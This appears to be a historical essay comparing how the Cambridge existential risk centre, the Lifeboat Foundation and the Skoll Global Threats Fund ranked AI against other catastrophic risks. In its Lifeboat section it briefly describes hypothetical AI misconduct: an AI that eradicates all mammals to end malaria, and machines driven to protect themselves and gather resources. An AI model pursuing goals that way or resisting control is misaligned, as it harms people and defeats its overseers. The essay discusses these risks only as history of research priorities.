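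Someone who put AI first could object that covering a wider range of risks still means choosing among them. A researcher who spends the year on bacteria is not spending it on AI, and dividing a budget equally is also a judgment about where it will do the most good. This is a fair objection to a funder with money to allocate, but it had less force against the Cambridge founders in 2013, who had almost no money to divide and needed support from scientists in many fields.

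A decade later, Price (2023) made the same argument in a more general form in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, a response to a *Nature* editorial that had urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday and concentrate on present harms. He argued that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He estimated that commercial aviation has about one serious accident per ten million flights, and suggested this rate as a very crude upper limit on the risk that people should accept from AI that could threaten the species. He also thought that anyone who wanted to dismiss the danger faced a much heavier burden of proof than anyone who wanted to take it seriously.

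This is a good rule for deciding which dangers to investigate, but a donor choosing between several that qualify needs another way to decide how much effort each should get. Price accepted that time and money are limited and that people have to choose. He recommended working on the immediate and long-term risks of AI together, and he expected other technologies to bring new catastrophic risks.

### Where Rees put AI

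Rees had been thinking about catastrophe for much longer than Price. In his 2003 book *Our Final Century*, he estimated that present civilization had no better than even odds of surviving the century. The estimate counted a collapse that left many people alive as well as human extinction. Tickell quoted it in a review of the book, *A darker future for our pale blue dot*, but doubted it and had more faith in human ingenuity. Baum later questioned it too.

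In *A planet on the brink of oblivion*, an article that appeared shortly before the book, Rees worried about embittered loners and dissident groups in a world vulnerable to new biological or computer threats. Even one such person might be enough to cause a catastrophe. The danger grows as technology gives more people more destructive power, and it does not require a new kind of mind. Price noted in 2013 that Rees's work focused mostly on biotechnology.

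Rees returned to the subject in March 2013 with an editorial for *Science*, *Denial of Catastrophic Risks*. He complained that people in rich countries fret too much about unlikely air crashes and traces of carcinogens in food, and too little about disasters that have never happened but could devastate the world if they happened once. He wrote that some of the imagined scenarios might be science fiction, while others might be disquietingly real.

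He was more specific about AI in an answer for the website Edge, where he asked whether people should worry about "another SF scenario", in which a network of computers developed a mind of its own and threatened everyone. One passage in that answer is almost identical to one in the editorial. In an interview with WNYC Studios, he listed nuclear war, bioterrorism, pandemics, cyberterrorism and climate change, then added that "perhaps" computer networks would develop a mind of their own. He said this might or might not be science fiction.

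*The overlooked risks that threaten our world* (Rees, January 2014) began with climate change and the smallish probability of extreme warming, then covered cyberattacks and breakdowns in communications. "More speculatively", Rees then imagined people making lethal viruses in home laboratories, and asked what might happen if someone created an AI smarter than humans.

AI comes last in all these lists. Order of mention in an interview is weak evidence of priorities, but Rees also repeatedly described AI as the least certain item. He could still have thought it important, since in the 2014 interview he also called home-made viruses speculative, and they were one of his chief fears.

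Rees wanted the centre to bring scientists together to draw up a register of new risks and separate those worth thinking about from those that belonged in science fiction. AI was a candidate for the register. Tallinn thought the case for worrying about AI was already strong enough to act on, while Rees expected the research to show how seriously to take the risk.

The South China Morning Post's *Cambridge University study centre focuses on risks that could annihilate mankind* reported that Rees compared this work to fire insurance. People decide whether insurance is worthwhile by multiplying the probability of a fire by the damage it would do. The same calculation could rank the risks if anyone had reliable probabilities, and AI might come first because the damage could be total. Rees used the calculation only to argue that improbable disasters deserved study.

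### Tallinn's reputational problem

In the talk that the Future of Life Institute published, Tallinn later described the centre's founding and said that it "pretty much took care of the reputational problem". He credited its "strategically chosen name", the credibility of Cambridge University and the distinguished people on its advisory board. On its own, the remark might suggest that the founders included more respectable risks to disguise an AI project.

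By Tallinn's account, influential people ignored the argument about AI because of who was making it. He had found the argument in the writings of Yudkowsky, who worked outside both universities and industry. Tallinn believed that a precise enough argument should be judged on its logic, but he recognized that many people judge an argument by the reputation of its source. Almost nobody with influence had listened, apart from the investor Peter Thiel. Tallinn first used his own standing as a Skype founder to give talks on AI around the world, which he described as an uphill battle. Then he met Price, who introduced him to Rees.

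So Tallinn did want the centre to help the case for AI safety. He did not explain what was strategic about the name. He may have meant that it leaves out AI, which many people associated with science fiction, or that it sounds like an academic subject. He joked that the centre's main contribution had been to answer the question "existential risks? says who?" The joke is about the authority of the people involved, and it applies equally to biotechnology and AI. He also said that he did not remember explicitly planning to win reputational support and only recognized the approach in retrospect.

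Price talked openly about respectability from the start. When the university announced the centre, he argued that if these risks were significant, leaving them outside serious investigation for sociological reasons would be an additional danger. Hui (2012), in *Cambridge to study technology's risk to humans*, quoted him as saying that people tended to regard AI as a "flakey concern" and that the founders wanted to push it forward in the respectable scientific community. Speaking to the South China Morning Post about the centre's advisers, who included Stephen Hawking and the geneticist George Church, Price said the subject would be much harder to sideline once enough distinguished people had lent their names.

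Early publicity for the centre emphasised AI, so the founders were probably not using the other risks to disguise their interest in it. The university's announcement began with I. J. Good's 1965 paper on ultra-intelligent machines and was mostly about AI. Hui's report for the Associated Press opened with the question of whether computers could become cleverer than humans and take over the world. Rees had been writing about biological threats for years before Price shared a taxi with Tallinn, so his involvement is enough to explain their inclusion.

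The wide remit probably helped the centre's reputation. An economist concerned about the environment or a zoologist worried about bacteria could join the board without endorsing Tallinn's view of AI. Their membership is therefore weak evidence of how AI compares with other risks. They had agreed that extinction was worth studying, but some may have thought that AI was the least likely cause.

Tallinn could support a centre with a wide remit while still putting AI first himself, since he did not rely on the centre alone. In early 2011, before he met Price, he had approached Demis Hassabis, a founder of the AI company DeepMind, after hearing him speak at a conference. Tallinn then invested in the company and joined its board. He later invested in another AI company, Vicarious, and described his strategy as buying a chance to hang around in the kitchen and talk about safety.

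### A plan without a research team

The founders announced the centre before they had secured premises or long-term funding. Price then contacted the Future of Humanity Institute about applying for grants together. In January 2013 they asked the European Research Council to fund a project called "A New Science of Existential Risk". The grant would have paid for the centre's first research programme, planned to last five years. Price, Rees and Bostrom were to lead the programme with Partha Dasgupta, a Cambridge economist who studied sustainability and what people owe to future generations.

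The application passed the first two rounds, and the council was due to make its final decision at the end of 2013. The centre expected to hire a full research team the following spring if the application succeeded. It probably failed, since the centre's executive director credited a different funder with getting its research started and said that traditional funding bodies did not easily support such work.

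Tallinn provided what The Independent called the "seedcorn money". It paid for lectures, workshops, publicity, grant applications and part of an Oxford institute manager's time. Cambridge's centre for research in the arts, social sciences and humanities housed the new organization and handled its logistics.

The centre had no research team before 2014, so the evidence for its priorities until then is what its founders said and planned. Tallinn gave AI priority but was willing to fund a wider centre. This does not show that he considered the other risks equally important, since most of his money went towards setting up the organization.

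The plans show that the centre never intended to work on AI alone. By early 2014 it had settled on synthetic biology, AI and extreme environmental threats as its main areas, according to the South China Morning Post. These match the founders' interests fairly closely. Synthetic biology was among Rees's chief worries, and AI was the issue Price found most compelling. Price also said that his first conversation with William Sutherland, a Cambridge zoologist and adviser to the centre, had a big impact on him. Nuclear war was not one of the main areas, although Coghlan had listed it at the launch.

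### A separate centre for AI

The Templeton World Charity Foundation paid for a team of five postdoctoral researchers at the centre, whose subjects included spotting future risks, responsible innovation, and how an AI should make decisions. Other funders paid for work on synthetic biology, environmental tipping points and AI policy. In about 2017, the journalist Richard Sergay interviewed Price and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the centre's executive director, who said that the foundation's support had been central to the centre's recent success. The foundation had commissioned the interviews, so he had a reason to be generous about its role, but the range of subjects shows that the centre did not put all its researchers on AI once it could afford them.

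Ó hÉigeartaigh's own worries were just as varied. He thought that the threat of nuclear war had never really gone away, and that warming of two or three degrees might set off feedbacks leading to five or six. He also worried about the loss of species, which the biologist Paul Ehrlich had compared in a lecture at the centre to removing rivets from an aeroplane. The first few may make no difference, but eventually a wing falls off. Ó hÉigeartaigh called AI "something of an x factor". He thought it was not yet capable enough to cause a global catastrophe, but could become so within 20 to 50 years. He also hoped that AI would help with some of the other risks by improving people's understanding of climate change and the loss of species.

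Price, by contrast, said the centre focused on the possibility of new existential risks from new technologies, with related subjects such as extreme climate change on the periphery. He said nuclear war was a very serious risk but had never been one of the centre's main concerns. The founders had chosen new technologies because these seemed understudied and were changing quickly.

Price put the risks from synthetic biology and AI each somewhere between zero and 10%, a range too wide to show which was larger, and warned that this was a philosopher's rough guess. He thought most engineered pandemics would fall short of an existential catastrophe, even if they killed millions. To threaten civilization or humanity as a whole, a pathogen would have to be among the worst imaginable or attack something everyone depends on, such as every species of grass. This resembles Shulman's point about survivors,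 but Price did not conclude that the centre should concentrate on AI.

He gave a practical reason for keeping the remit wide, which did not depend on the size of the risks. Sharp lines between existential and merely catastrophic risks would cut across academic departments and individual researchers' interests, and he wanted people to work across those lines. A centre that does not require every project to be about human extinction can make better use of someone who studies crop diseases, and a larger community may notice dangers that a small group of specialists would miss. The drawback is that some of the centre's work will concern disasters that the founders considered less important.

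AI did get its own centre, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which began as what Price called a spin-off from the existential risk centre. He was its academic director from 2016 to 2021. It also studied how people could make the most of AI, so it was not an AI-first organization in the Singularity Institute's sense. Price compared AI to a self-driving car, which should take its passengers safely from A to B. He said people want safety from AI in general too, but have very little idea where B is.

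The new centre shows that by 2016 there was enough interest in AI at Cambridge to support a separate institution. The older centre kept its wider list of risks and continued to study AI as well, so the new centre is not evidence that the founders had come to rank AI above all other risks. Rees joined Price in the new centre. A few years after he had called a computer network with a mind of its own an "SF scenario", The Long and Short's *We need the best of human intelligence to make the best of artificial intelligence* listed him among the new centre's affiliates.

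## Where did the Lifeboat Foundation place AI among its programs?

In its early years, the Lifeboat Foundation left AI for later and started work on biological weapons, nanotechnology, asteroids and space settlement. Its best-documented reason was that it expected biotechnology and nanotechnology to become dangerous sooner. It did expect a technological singularity, the point at which machines smarter than people would change the world in ways no one could predict, and it accepted much of the Singularity Institute's reasoning about superintelligence. Its lists of programs are better evidence of what its members worried about than of what they did, because a program could be little more than a report that volunteers wrote and readers could add to.

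### A response to 11 September

Eric Klien, who ran a web hosting company, founded the Lifeboat Foundation in 2002, according to his biography on its *Advisory Board* page. *Lifeboat Foundation*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Monoskop, gives 2009, but that is too late. In October 2005, Klien sold his company to work on the foundation full time and invited the computer scientist Scott Aaronson to join its scientific advisory board.

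Philippe Van Nedervelde, the foundation's spokesman, explained its origin in a 2007 interview excerpted in the Lifeboat Foundation's *Archive for the 'lifeboat' category* (2007). He said that the attacks of 11 September 2001 convinced Klien that ever smaller groups could do ever more damage, and that Klien incorporated the foundation within months. Klien had attended meetings on nanotechnology at MIT in the late 1980s and expected worse to follow the attacks. He feared people who would use a technology as a weapon, which is close to Rees's worry about embittered loners, while the Singularity Institute feared a machine that nobody meant to be dangerous.

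The early foundation focused mostly on nanotechnology. Patrick Salsbury, quoted in the Foresight Institute's *lifeboat foundation overstating nanotech dangers*, liked the idea of moving into space but found the foundation's website alarmist. The site described "gray goo," in which tiny machines copy themselves until they have consumed all life, as inevitable. In *Missing the boat*, Aaronson (2005) described the foundation as advocating a "space ark" in case this happened.

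Aaronson declined Klien's invitation. He thought grey goo was unlikely and considered climate change, nuclear proliferation, and the loss of forests and fresh water more pressing. He also doubted that anyone could tell which precautions would help against such an unlikely event, since a precaution might make things worse. Karnofsky later raised a similar doubt about research on AI.

### AI in the second tier

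The foundation launched four programs in August 2006, on biological weapons, information networks, nanotechnology and space habitats, and planned 11 more, according to KurzweilAI's *Lifeboat Foundation announces new existential-risk programs* (2006). Wikipedia's *Lifeboat Foundation* article, as archived that October, still listed AI among the future programs.

An undated brochure, probably from late 2006 or 2007, sorts the foundation's programs into current, future and long-range. The table compares where the brochure placed the main dangers with the current programs on the foundation's website in 2026.

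| Danger | Brochure | Website in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons and pandemics | Current | Current |
| Nanotechnology weapons | Current | Current |
| Asteroids | Current | Current |
| Attacks on the internet | Current | Current |
| Unfriendly AI | Future | Current |
| Nuclear war | Future | No current program of its own |
| Climate change | Future | No current program of its own |
| Hostile aliens | Long-range | No current program |

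The six current programs in the Lifeboat Foundation brochure focused heavily on nanotechnology. One dealt with nanotechnology weapons, and the internet program addressed the fear that attackers might one day alter what the world's nanofactories produced. A third proposed using surveillance to catch terrorists before they could launch nuclear, biological or nanotechnological attacks. The brochure quotes the inventor Ray Kurzweil, an adviser to the foundation, who warned that a self-replicating pathogen, "whether biological or nanotechnology based", could destroy civilization within days or weeks. He did not mention AI in that passage. The foundation chose the quotation, so it is better evidence of the foundation's concerns than of Kurzweil's.

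The Lifeboat Foundation gave AI a single line under future programs, promising a "UFAI-Shield" to protect against unfriendly AI. The line came last only because the list was alphabetical. The same tier also covered nuclear war, global warming, particle accelerator accidents and the preservation of people's personalities by freezing or by copying them into computers. The foundation had put off work on both AI and nuclear war, so it had not judged AI the less serious of the two.

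### What the foundation could afford

The brochure gives no budget for any of the programs. The foundation supported a $100 billion program to develop defences against biological viruses, but that is about 90,000 times what the Singularity Institute spent in 2012, and only governments could have paid for it. A writer on the foundation's blog admitted in 2007 that its resources were not particularly large, even for a non-profit.

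The Lifeboat Foundation's *Launch of NanoShield Fund* (2008) announced an early attempt to pay for research on nanotechnology. The fund's goal at the time was to finance a study by the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas. Van Nedervelde said the foundation would not pay for orbiting laser platforms in the near future but could "do something today".

Freitas wanted to test whether grey goo was possible. Kurzweil had imagined nanobots spreading quietly until they had used one in every 10¹⁵ carbon atoms in living things. They would then need only about 50 doublings to consume the rest (2⁵⁰ is about 10¹⁵), which he thought might take 90 minutes. But Freitas had found that some of the chemical reactions needed to build with diamond were barely reliable at room temperature. He told KurzweilAI, for its article *Lifeboat Foundation signs 500th member of scientific advisory board* (2008), that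 errors might prevent such machines from copying themselves in the wild, or greatly slow the copying.

The study was a sensible use of a small budget because, if it showed that grey goo could not spread, the foundation could move its effort to another danger. AI was an obvious candidate.

The foundation's advisory board grew faster than the foundation's resources, from 221 members in October 2006 to 500 in January 2008 and more than 3,000 according to Klien's current biography. Advisers lend their names and perhaps some advice, so the board's size is a poor measure of how much work the foundation could do.

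Ashlee Vance profiled the foundation for *The New York Times* in July 2010, under the headline "The Lifeboat Foundation: Battling Asteroids, Nanobots and A.I." In April 2013, while Wikipedia editors were debating whether to delete their article on the foundation, ripper234 (2013) saved a copy in *Export of the Wikipedia article about Lifeboat Foundation*. The Wikipedia article cited Vance for the claim that much of the money the foundation raised went to research projects at universities and other institutes. It also listed 38 advisory boards, including one for robotics and AI.

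### Why AI did not come first

Klien's colleagues knew the argument for putting AI first. Michael Anissimov, the foundation's fundraising director, had recently been advocacy director of the Singularity Institute. Michael Vassar, who later planned the Institute's panel on diet and nutrition, was the foundation's director of long-term strategy in 2006. The brochure listed "non-friendly superintelligence" first among its examples of what might cause a doomsday.

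The Lifeboat Foundation's *FAQ*, written before the Singularity Institute changed its name in 2013, explains the order most clearly. Genetics was "already dangerous today" because a small laboratory could release an engineered germ and kill tens of millions of people. Advanced nanotechnology might arrive by 2020 and set off an arms race. Robotics, which here included AI, could become dangerous "as early as 2035".

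If these dates were right, the Friendly AI that Yudkowsky hoped to use against nanotechnology would arrive about 15 years too late. But if a safe design would take years to prepare, the dates were not a reason to delay work on AI.

Timing cannot explain the whole list, because nuclear weapons already existed and were still in the second tier with AI. Van Nedervelde had also told KurzweilAI that an organization was needed to think about the long term, since governments and corporations thought only about the short term. By that standard, a danger expected in 2035 was the kind the foundation should have been working on.

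The foundation may also have left AI to the specialists. In its FAQ, it answers the question of how to protect people from advances in robotics with one sentence supporting the Singularity Institute's proposal for Friendly AI. On nuclear weapons, it supports a Nuclear Threat Initiative proposal to speed up the removal of dangerous weapons from the former Soviet Union. But the foundation did not give its support for other groups' proposals as a reason for delaying its own AI program, and it started an asteroid program even though it also backed other people's plans to find and deflect asteroids.

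The foundation's volunteer structure probably affected the order of its programs too. The foundation invited public participation when it launched its programs, and advisers wrote reports on subjects they knew. So a program was likely to start when somebody wanted to write about it, even if other programs were more urgent. Some later programs, such as those on slowing ageing and scientific freedom, had little to do with catastrophe, which suggests that members' interests shaped the list. This is an inference, since the foundation never said it let members set its priorities.

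Space settlement appealed to people who worried about many disasters at once, and the foundation described space colonies as a fallback in case its other defences failed. The foundation argued in its FAQ that Earth would need security six million times as strict as a colony's to have the same chance of survival, because Earth had so many more people. With about six billion people on Earth, that implies a colony of around a thousand. The calculation treats each person as a possible attacker, which again fits the fear of small groups with powerful weapons.

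A colony would be much less useful against a superintelligence. As one reader commented on Aaronson's post, hostile robots could easily chase down people fleeing in spaceships. The foundation seems to have understood this, since it recommended colonies against nanotechnology, antimatter bombs and particle accelerator accidents, but offered only Friendly AI as protection against AI. General insurance may have drawn attention away from AI, but it could not replace work on AI itself.

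### A proposal to rank the risks

In the blog post *Risks Not Worth Worrying About*, published on 21 August 2007, a contributor whom readers called Tom urged the Lifeboat Foundation to stop trying to cover everything and concentrate its finite budget where it could do the most good. He thought it could ignore anything it had no power to change, and should give low priority to well-known political problems, since a small group would spend a lot to achieve little there.

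Like Bostrom, he dismissed most natural disasters because people had survived them for so long. He recommended estimating their probability with Laplace's law of succession, the 1/(n + 2) rule that Barrett and colleagues later applied to false alarms. After 1,000 centuries without extinction, the rule gives a 1/1,002, or about 0.1%, chance of extinction in the next century. One reader objected that this might be too reassuring, because only people in civilizations lucky enough to survive can make the calculation.

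Tom gave lower priority to asteroids, climate change, nuclear war and terrorism. He saw no need for a separate plan against terrorists because "a virus, nanoreplicator or UFAI" would be equally deadly whoever released it. That left those three dangers as his priorities, and he did not rank them. Another reader argued for favoring neglected risks and suggested that the foundation publish rough estimates of what other groups were spending on each risk. Nobody in the discussion applied the argument about neglect to AI, although it was one of the Singularity Institute's best arguments.

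The foundation did not shorten its list after Tom's post. Five months later, it had 24 programs, up from the 15 it had launched or planned in 2006, and it still advertised asteroids as a danger. Its website now includes the X-Risks Network, a project that aims to find the most effective ways of reducing existential risk. This is closer to what Tom wanted and to the comparative research Baum proposed at GCRI.

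### What the AI program proposed

The Lifeboat Foundation eventually gave AI its own program. Bach, Berleant, Potapov and other advisers wrote the program's report, *AIShield*. The current text must date from 2013 or later because it uses MIRI's new name, and it also mentions Elon Musk's concern about AI. An earlier version may have existed.

Bach and colleagues supported MIRI's Friendly AI proposal and added proposals of their own. They wanted machines built with empathy, regular checks for signs of self-awareness, and equal rights for any artificial general intelligence, in the hope that it would later respect human rights. They also suggested treating farm animals better to set an example for it. These proposals rested on the assumption that a machine would learn decency from people's behavior, but Yudkowsky had warned against expecting an AI to share human concerns at all.

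Elsewhere the report is much closer to Yudkowsky's view. It describes a hypothetical AI that is told to eradicate malaria and does so by eradicating all mammals. It also warns that almost any goal would give a machine a reason to protect itself and gather resources. The report calls such unintended consequences the most important risk and says there had been far too little research on them. But it also says the main focus should be on people who deliberately give an AI malevolent goals, since Musk and others had drawn attention to the danger of AI going wrong by itself. It does not specify which of these problems the program should work on first.

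Bach and colleagues wrote that people did not know how to guard against risks such as intelligent machines taking over ("we don't know how to do it"), but that they did know how to think and debate.

In April 2015 the foundation tried something more practical, launching a prototype called Interactive Friendly AI. The Lifeboat Foundation (2015) cited recent concern from Bill Gates, Stephen Hawking, Musk and Steve Wozniak, and complained that most research on Friendly AI produced only papers. It hoped that something people could use would attract public interest and more research. The prototype was more a publicity project than a technical solution. In January 2025 the foundation was still asking for money to begin "the early steps in constructing an AIShield".

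The foundation's awards show AI becoming more prominent. It gave its Guardian Award, for people who warn of future dangers, to the investor Warren Buffett in 2002 and to Kurzweil in 2005. It chose Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, in 2023 and Roman Yampolskiy in 2025. The Lifeboat Foundation (2025) credited Yampolskiy with coining the term "AI safety" and praised him for talking about a major impact from AI within two years, "not in the far future". This supports the timing explanation, since the foundation gave AI more attention as it came to expect the danger sooner. But in 2026 its website still described biological weapons and emerging diseases as probably the most immediate danger to life on Earth.

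## Why was AI not among the Skoll Global Threats Fund's five threats?

The Skoll Global Threats Fund began with five threats and never added a sixth, whereas the Lifeboat Foundation kept adding dangers to its list. Jeff Skoll chose the five in 2009, apparently from problems that already worried him. AI would have met most of the fund's later definition of a global threat, though its urgency would have been harder to argue. No known statement or grant shows that anyone at the fund considered AI, so its absence from the list is not evidence that the fund rejected it.

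### How Skoll chose the threats

Skoll was the first president of eBay. He spent part of his fortune supporting people who start organizations to solve social problems, and part on Participant Media, the film company behind the climate documentary *An Inconvenient Truth*. In April 2009 he committed $100 million to a new fund and hired Larry Brilliant to run it. Brilliant was an epidemiologist who had helped eradicate smallpox and then led Google's philanthropic arm.

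The fund was originally called the Skoll Urgent Threats Fund. According to eBrandz's *Ex Google.org Chief Larry Brilliant Leaves To Combat “Urgent Threats” At Skoll Foundation* (2009), the launch announcement already named all five threats: climate change, water scarcity, pandemics, nuclear proliferation and conflict in the Middle East. At that point, Brilliant still had to develop the fund's strategy.

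He described the origin of the list to Peace Magazine in December 2017. Skoll had visited him in India, where they saw children drinking from a stream while another child defecated in it 100 yards away. After returning home, Skoll said that five things could bring humanity to its knees and ruin the good work that everyone else was trying to do. He was recalling events from more than eight years earlier, but his account fits the announcement. Nothing in either account suggests that Skoll considered a longer list of dangers and removed AI from it.

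The five threats also suited the people and tools Skoll had. Brilliant knew epidemics, and Skoll's company had made a successful film about the climate. *The Urgent Threats We Face* (Brilliant, 2009) describes a plan to combine grants with advocacy and films that would change public opinion. A film could help pass a climate law but could do little for technical research on AI.

Brilliant thought the threats were closely connected. In his view, global warming worsened pandemics, water shortages and the gap between rich and poor. In 2017 he called the melting of the Himalayas one of the world's biggest threats, because Pakistan, India and China compete for the water and all have nuclear weapons. This resembles Baum's argument that one disaster can cause another, although Skoll and Brilliant applied the idea only to dangers already on their list.

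The fund worked on several hazards but had no all-hazards mandate, which would have required it to be ready to work on others. It left out asteroids, volcanic eruptions and nanotechnology as well as AI. When it closed its Middle East program after a few years, it continued with the other four. People in the field classified the fund differently. In the interviews behind GiveWell's 2014 overview, Baum named it among the organizations doing cross-cutting work on catastrophic risk, while Shulman left it out of his list of groups that explicitly worked on existential risk.

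### Would AI have met the fund's definition?

Devex's *Skoll Global Threats Fund*, a profile on a website for aid workers, preserves the fund's definition of a global threat, and the same wording was online by April 2012. The definition covers the scale of the harm, the need for countries to act together, the way a threat grows, and the consequences of delay. Nobody at the fund seems to have published a comparison of AI with this definition. The comparison below is therefore a reconstruction, based on what people believed about AI in 2012.

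The fund required a global threat to have the potential to kill or debilitate very large numbers of people, or to cause serious economic or social disruption throughout the world. A superintelligence that killed everyone would qualify. The requirement set no minimum probability, and in *How to prevent the next global crisis*, Brilliant (2010) named uncertainty and low probability among the traits that the fund's threats shared. He had helped to survey leading influenza experts, who put the chance of a serious pandemic within ten years at 10%. He argued that this chance was worth worrying about if hundreds of millions of people might die.

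The same reasoning would support concern about AI, since the median participant in the 2008 Oxford survey gave it a 5% chance of causing extinction by 2100. But people estimating the risk from superintelligence had no past cases to study, unlike influenza experts, who could draw on a record of past pandemics.

The fund also required that no country could solve the problem alone. Whether AI met this condition depended on the remedy. If one team could build a Friendly AI that protected everyone, as Yudkowsky hoped, AI did not meet it. But if the remedy was to stop anyone from building a dangerous AI, every country able to build one would have to cooperate, as they would on nuclear weapons. Baum's political approach to AI would therefore have suited the fund much better than Yudkowsky's technical one.

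Under the definition, global threats were "often non-linear", meaning that they could grow suddenly or out of proportion to their causes. An intelligence explosion would be an extreme example. The word "often" means that non-linearity was typical but not required, so a skeptic who expected AI to improve gradually could not have excluded it on this ground alone.

AI fit the last part of the definition least well. A threat had to be likely to become "exponentially more difficult to manage" unless people began making serious progress within five to ten years. For a reader in 2012, that meant by 2022 at the latest. The disaster itself could come much later, and Brilliant accepted in his 2010 essay that many of the events he feared might not happen for a generation. Climate change qualifies because carbon dioxide accumulates, so every year of delay leaves more of it to deal with.

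For AI, the latest safe date to start work is the date when superintelligence arrives minus the number of years needed to make it safe. The table uses the median dates from Baum's 2009 survey, 2040 for even odds of a machine passing the Turing test and 2075 for a 90% chance, along with Price and Tallinn's mid-century date. If superintelligence followed immediately, which is the most urgent case, these would be the deadlines:

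| Arrival of superintelligence | If safety takes 10 years | If safety takes 20 years | If safety takes 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2040 | 2030 | 2020 | 2010 |
| 2050 | 2040 | 2030 | 2020 |
| 2075 | 2065 | 2055 | 2045 |

Only three of the nine deadlines fall by 2022, and all three depend on safety research taking at least 20 years. Yudkowsky thought it would take years, but he could not reliably estimate how many. Someone asking the fund for money would have had to argue both that AI would arrive early and that safety research would be slow, with little evidence for either.

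The definition also required that delay make the problem much harder. Yudkowsky thought delay would do this for AI. Karnofsky expected better software to make safety easier to achieve, and if he was right, AI would not meet this requirement, whatever the date.

The definition cannot explain why AI was not among the original five threats, because Skoll chose them before the fund had a strategy. It is better evidence of how the fund's staff might have responded if someone had later proposed a sixth.

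### Where the money went

In January 2010 the Skoll Global Threats Fund announced its first two grants. It gave $1 million to the Ploughshares Fund, which works against nuclear weapons, and $200,000 to J Street, an American group that supports a two-state solution to the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Most of the roughly $10 million that the fund granted in 2011 went to climate change.

InfluenceWatch, a website that sorts recipients partly by their politics, reports that the fund made $67 million in grants from 2010 to 2016. Its category for left-leaning groups combines climate campaigns with work on nuclear weapons and the Middle East, so its totals do not show how much went to each threat. The table instead sorts some of the main recipients by the threat they worked on.

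| Threat | Some of the main recipients, 2010–2016 |
|---|---|
| Climate change | Climate Reality Project, $10 million; Climate Nexus, $1.2 million; RepublicEn, $600,000 |
| Pandemics | Task Force for Global Health, $2.9 million; Chiang Mai University, $2.1 million; Children's Hospital of Boston, $1.6 million; International Society for Infectious Diseases, $1.3 million |
| Nuclear proliferation | Ploughshares Fund, $3 million; Global Zero, $700,000; Center for a New American Security, $200,000 |
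| Middle East conflict | J Street Education Fund, $1.3 million |
| Water scarcity | No obvious recipient among those named |

These grants total only about $25 million, so they are a poor guide to exact shares, and one decision could matter a lot. For example, the Climate Reality Project, founded by former US vice president Al Gore, received about 15% of everything the fund gave away in those seven years.

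Staff time was less concentrated on climate change. According to GiveWell's *A conversation with Jennifer Olsen on September 23, 2013* (2013), four of the fund's 13 employees worked on pandemics. The manager of the pandemics program said that pandemics and climate change were the fund's most developed areas.

The staff also considered where money could make a difference. Bruce Lowry, the director of policy and communications, explained the nuclear program in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Bruce Lowry on November 5, 2014* (2014). Many specialists saw a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan as the most tangible short-term danger, but American donors had few ways to influence it. The fund spent $1–2 million a year on nuclear security, mainly to support a peaceful settlement with Iran, where talks were already under way. This averaged between a tenth and a fifth of its grants.

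This is close to Baum's advice to rank actions instead of risks. The fund applied it within its nuclear program, but there is no sign that its staff compared spending more on Iran with spending on a danger outside the five. AI would have done well on neglectedness in such a comparison. Olsen said that few foundations besides Gates, Rockefeller and Skoll paid for work on pandemics, but even fewer donors supported work on AI risk. AI would probably have done badly on tractability, because nobody could point to an opportunity as definite as the Iran talks.

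### Did anyone propose AI?

InfluenceWatch names no AI group among the fund's recipients. But its two main categories cover only $49 million of the $67 million, and it names only some of the recipients in them. It also counted only recipients of at least $25,000 in those categories, so it would miss the $8,658 the fund paid Baum's institute for a climate project. It could also have missed a similarly small grant for AI, though nothing suggests there was one.

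The absence of a rejected application is even less informative, because the fund did not accept unsolicited proposals. It relied on its own contacts to suggest ideas, so an AI researcher would have needed an introduction. *How Jeff Skoll Approaches Climate Change*, a 2014 article about his philanthropy, criticized both the fund and the Skoll Foundation for having no program officers and publishing no grant guidelines.

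A few people could have provided one. Baum knew the case for AI well and had dealt with the fund over his climate project. Nick Beckstead, who interviewed Lowry in 2014, was a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute. The notes of that interview don't mention AI, but the interview was about nuclear weapons, so neither man had much reason to bring AI up.

The Skoll World Forum, a conference for people interested in social change, held a panel on catastrophic risk in the spring of 2012. *Skoll World Forum* (XiXiDu, 2012), a Less Wrong post, reproduces the fund's account of the discussion, which includes the quotation "What we're lacking is not IQ, but wisdom." The panelists talked about income inequality, failures of governance, poor leadership and the difficulty of turning information into wisdom.

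AI does not appear in the account, but the account includes only remarks that one person found memorable, so a panelist might have mentioned AI and the remark was left out. The panelists were also mostly discussing why people had failed to deal with problems they already knew about, which left little room for new dangers.

XiXiDu listed the fund alongside the Singularity Institute as an organization concerned with existential risk. None of the commenters on Less Wrong, where the argument for AI was most familiar, objected that AI was missing from the fund's five threats. One thought nuclear proliferation was the only truly global risk worth addressing at the time, and that Middle East conflict was dangerous to the world only as a trigger for it. There were only ten comments, so they are weak evidence of what most readers thought.

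Skoll may not have met anyone who took AI risk seriously when he drew up his list. Even Tallinn had met Yudkowsky only a month before the fund's launch. But Skoll and Brilliant both came from large internet companies, and Brilliant sat on a World Economic Forum committee on catastrophic risks, so they might well have heard some version of the argument for AI risk, and they might have found it unconvincing. The public record is consistent with all of these possibilities.

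Ignorance of AI risk is a weaker explanation for later choices. Cheney (2021), in *The Skoll Foundation broadens its strategy beyond social entrepreneurs*, reported that Skoll's main foundation, drawing partly on lessons from the fund, had chosen five priorities: health systems and pandemics, climate action, fairer economies, effective governance and racial justice. By then, warnings about AI had been prominent for years. But the foundation focused mainly on social entrepreneurs and did not claim to be choosing the greatest threats to humanity.

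### The search for common solutions

The fund began with the hope that its threats shared "causes, challenges and, potentially, cures". It looked for ways to improve governance, long-term thinking, public understanding of risk, access to information and cooperation between unlikely allies. In 2013 Olsen said it was still looking for solutions that would work across all five threats, including better data sharing and ways for ordinary people to collect data.

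One example was Flu Near You, a project that regularly asked volunteers whether anyone in their household had flu-like symptoms. It could reveal an outbreak before patients had seen a doctor. The fund planned a similar project in Thailand and was studying what persuaded people to take part. Reports from the public might also help monitor a drought, but they would be much less useful for finding out what a government was doing with its uranium.

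When the fund closed in December 2017, it published an 18-page account of its lessons. According to Giving Evidence's review of that account, *What the Skoll Global Threats Fund learnt with its $100 million* (2017), the fund admitted that it had been wrong to start by looking for solutions common to all the threats, and it later settled on tackling them one by one. Brilliant similarly told Peace Magazine that the threats "all had very different solutions". He thought pandemics were in a way the easiest, because no organized lobby wants more of them, whereas the coal and oil industries benefit from the causes of climate change.

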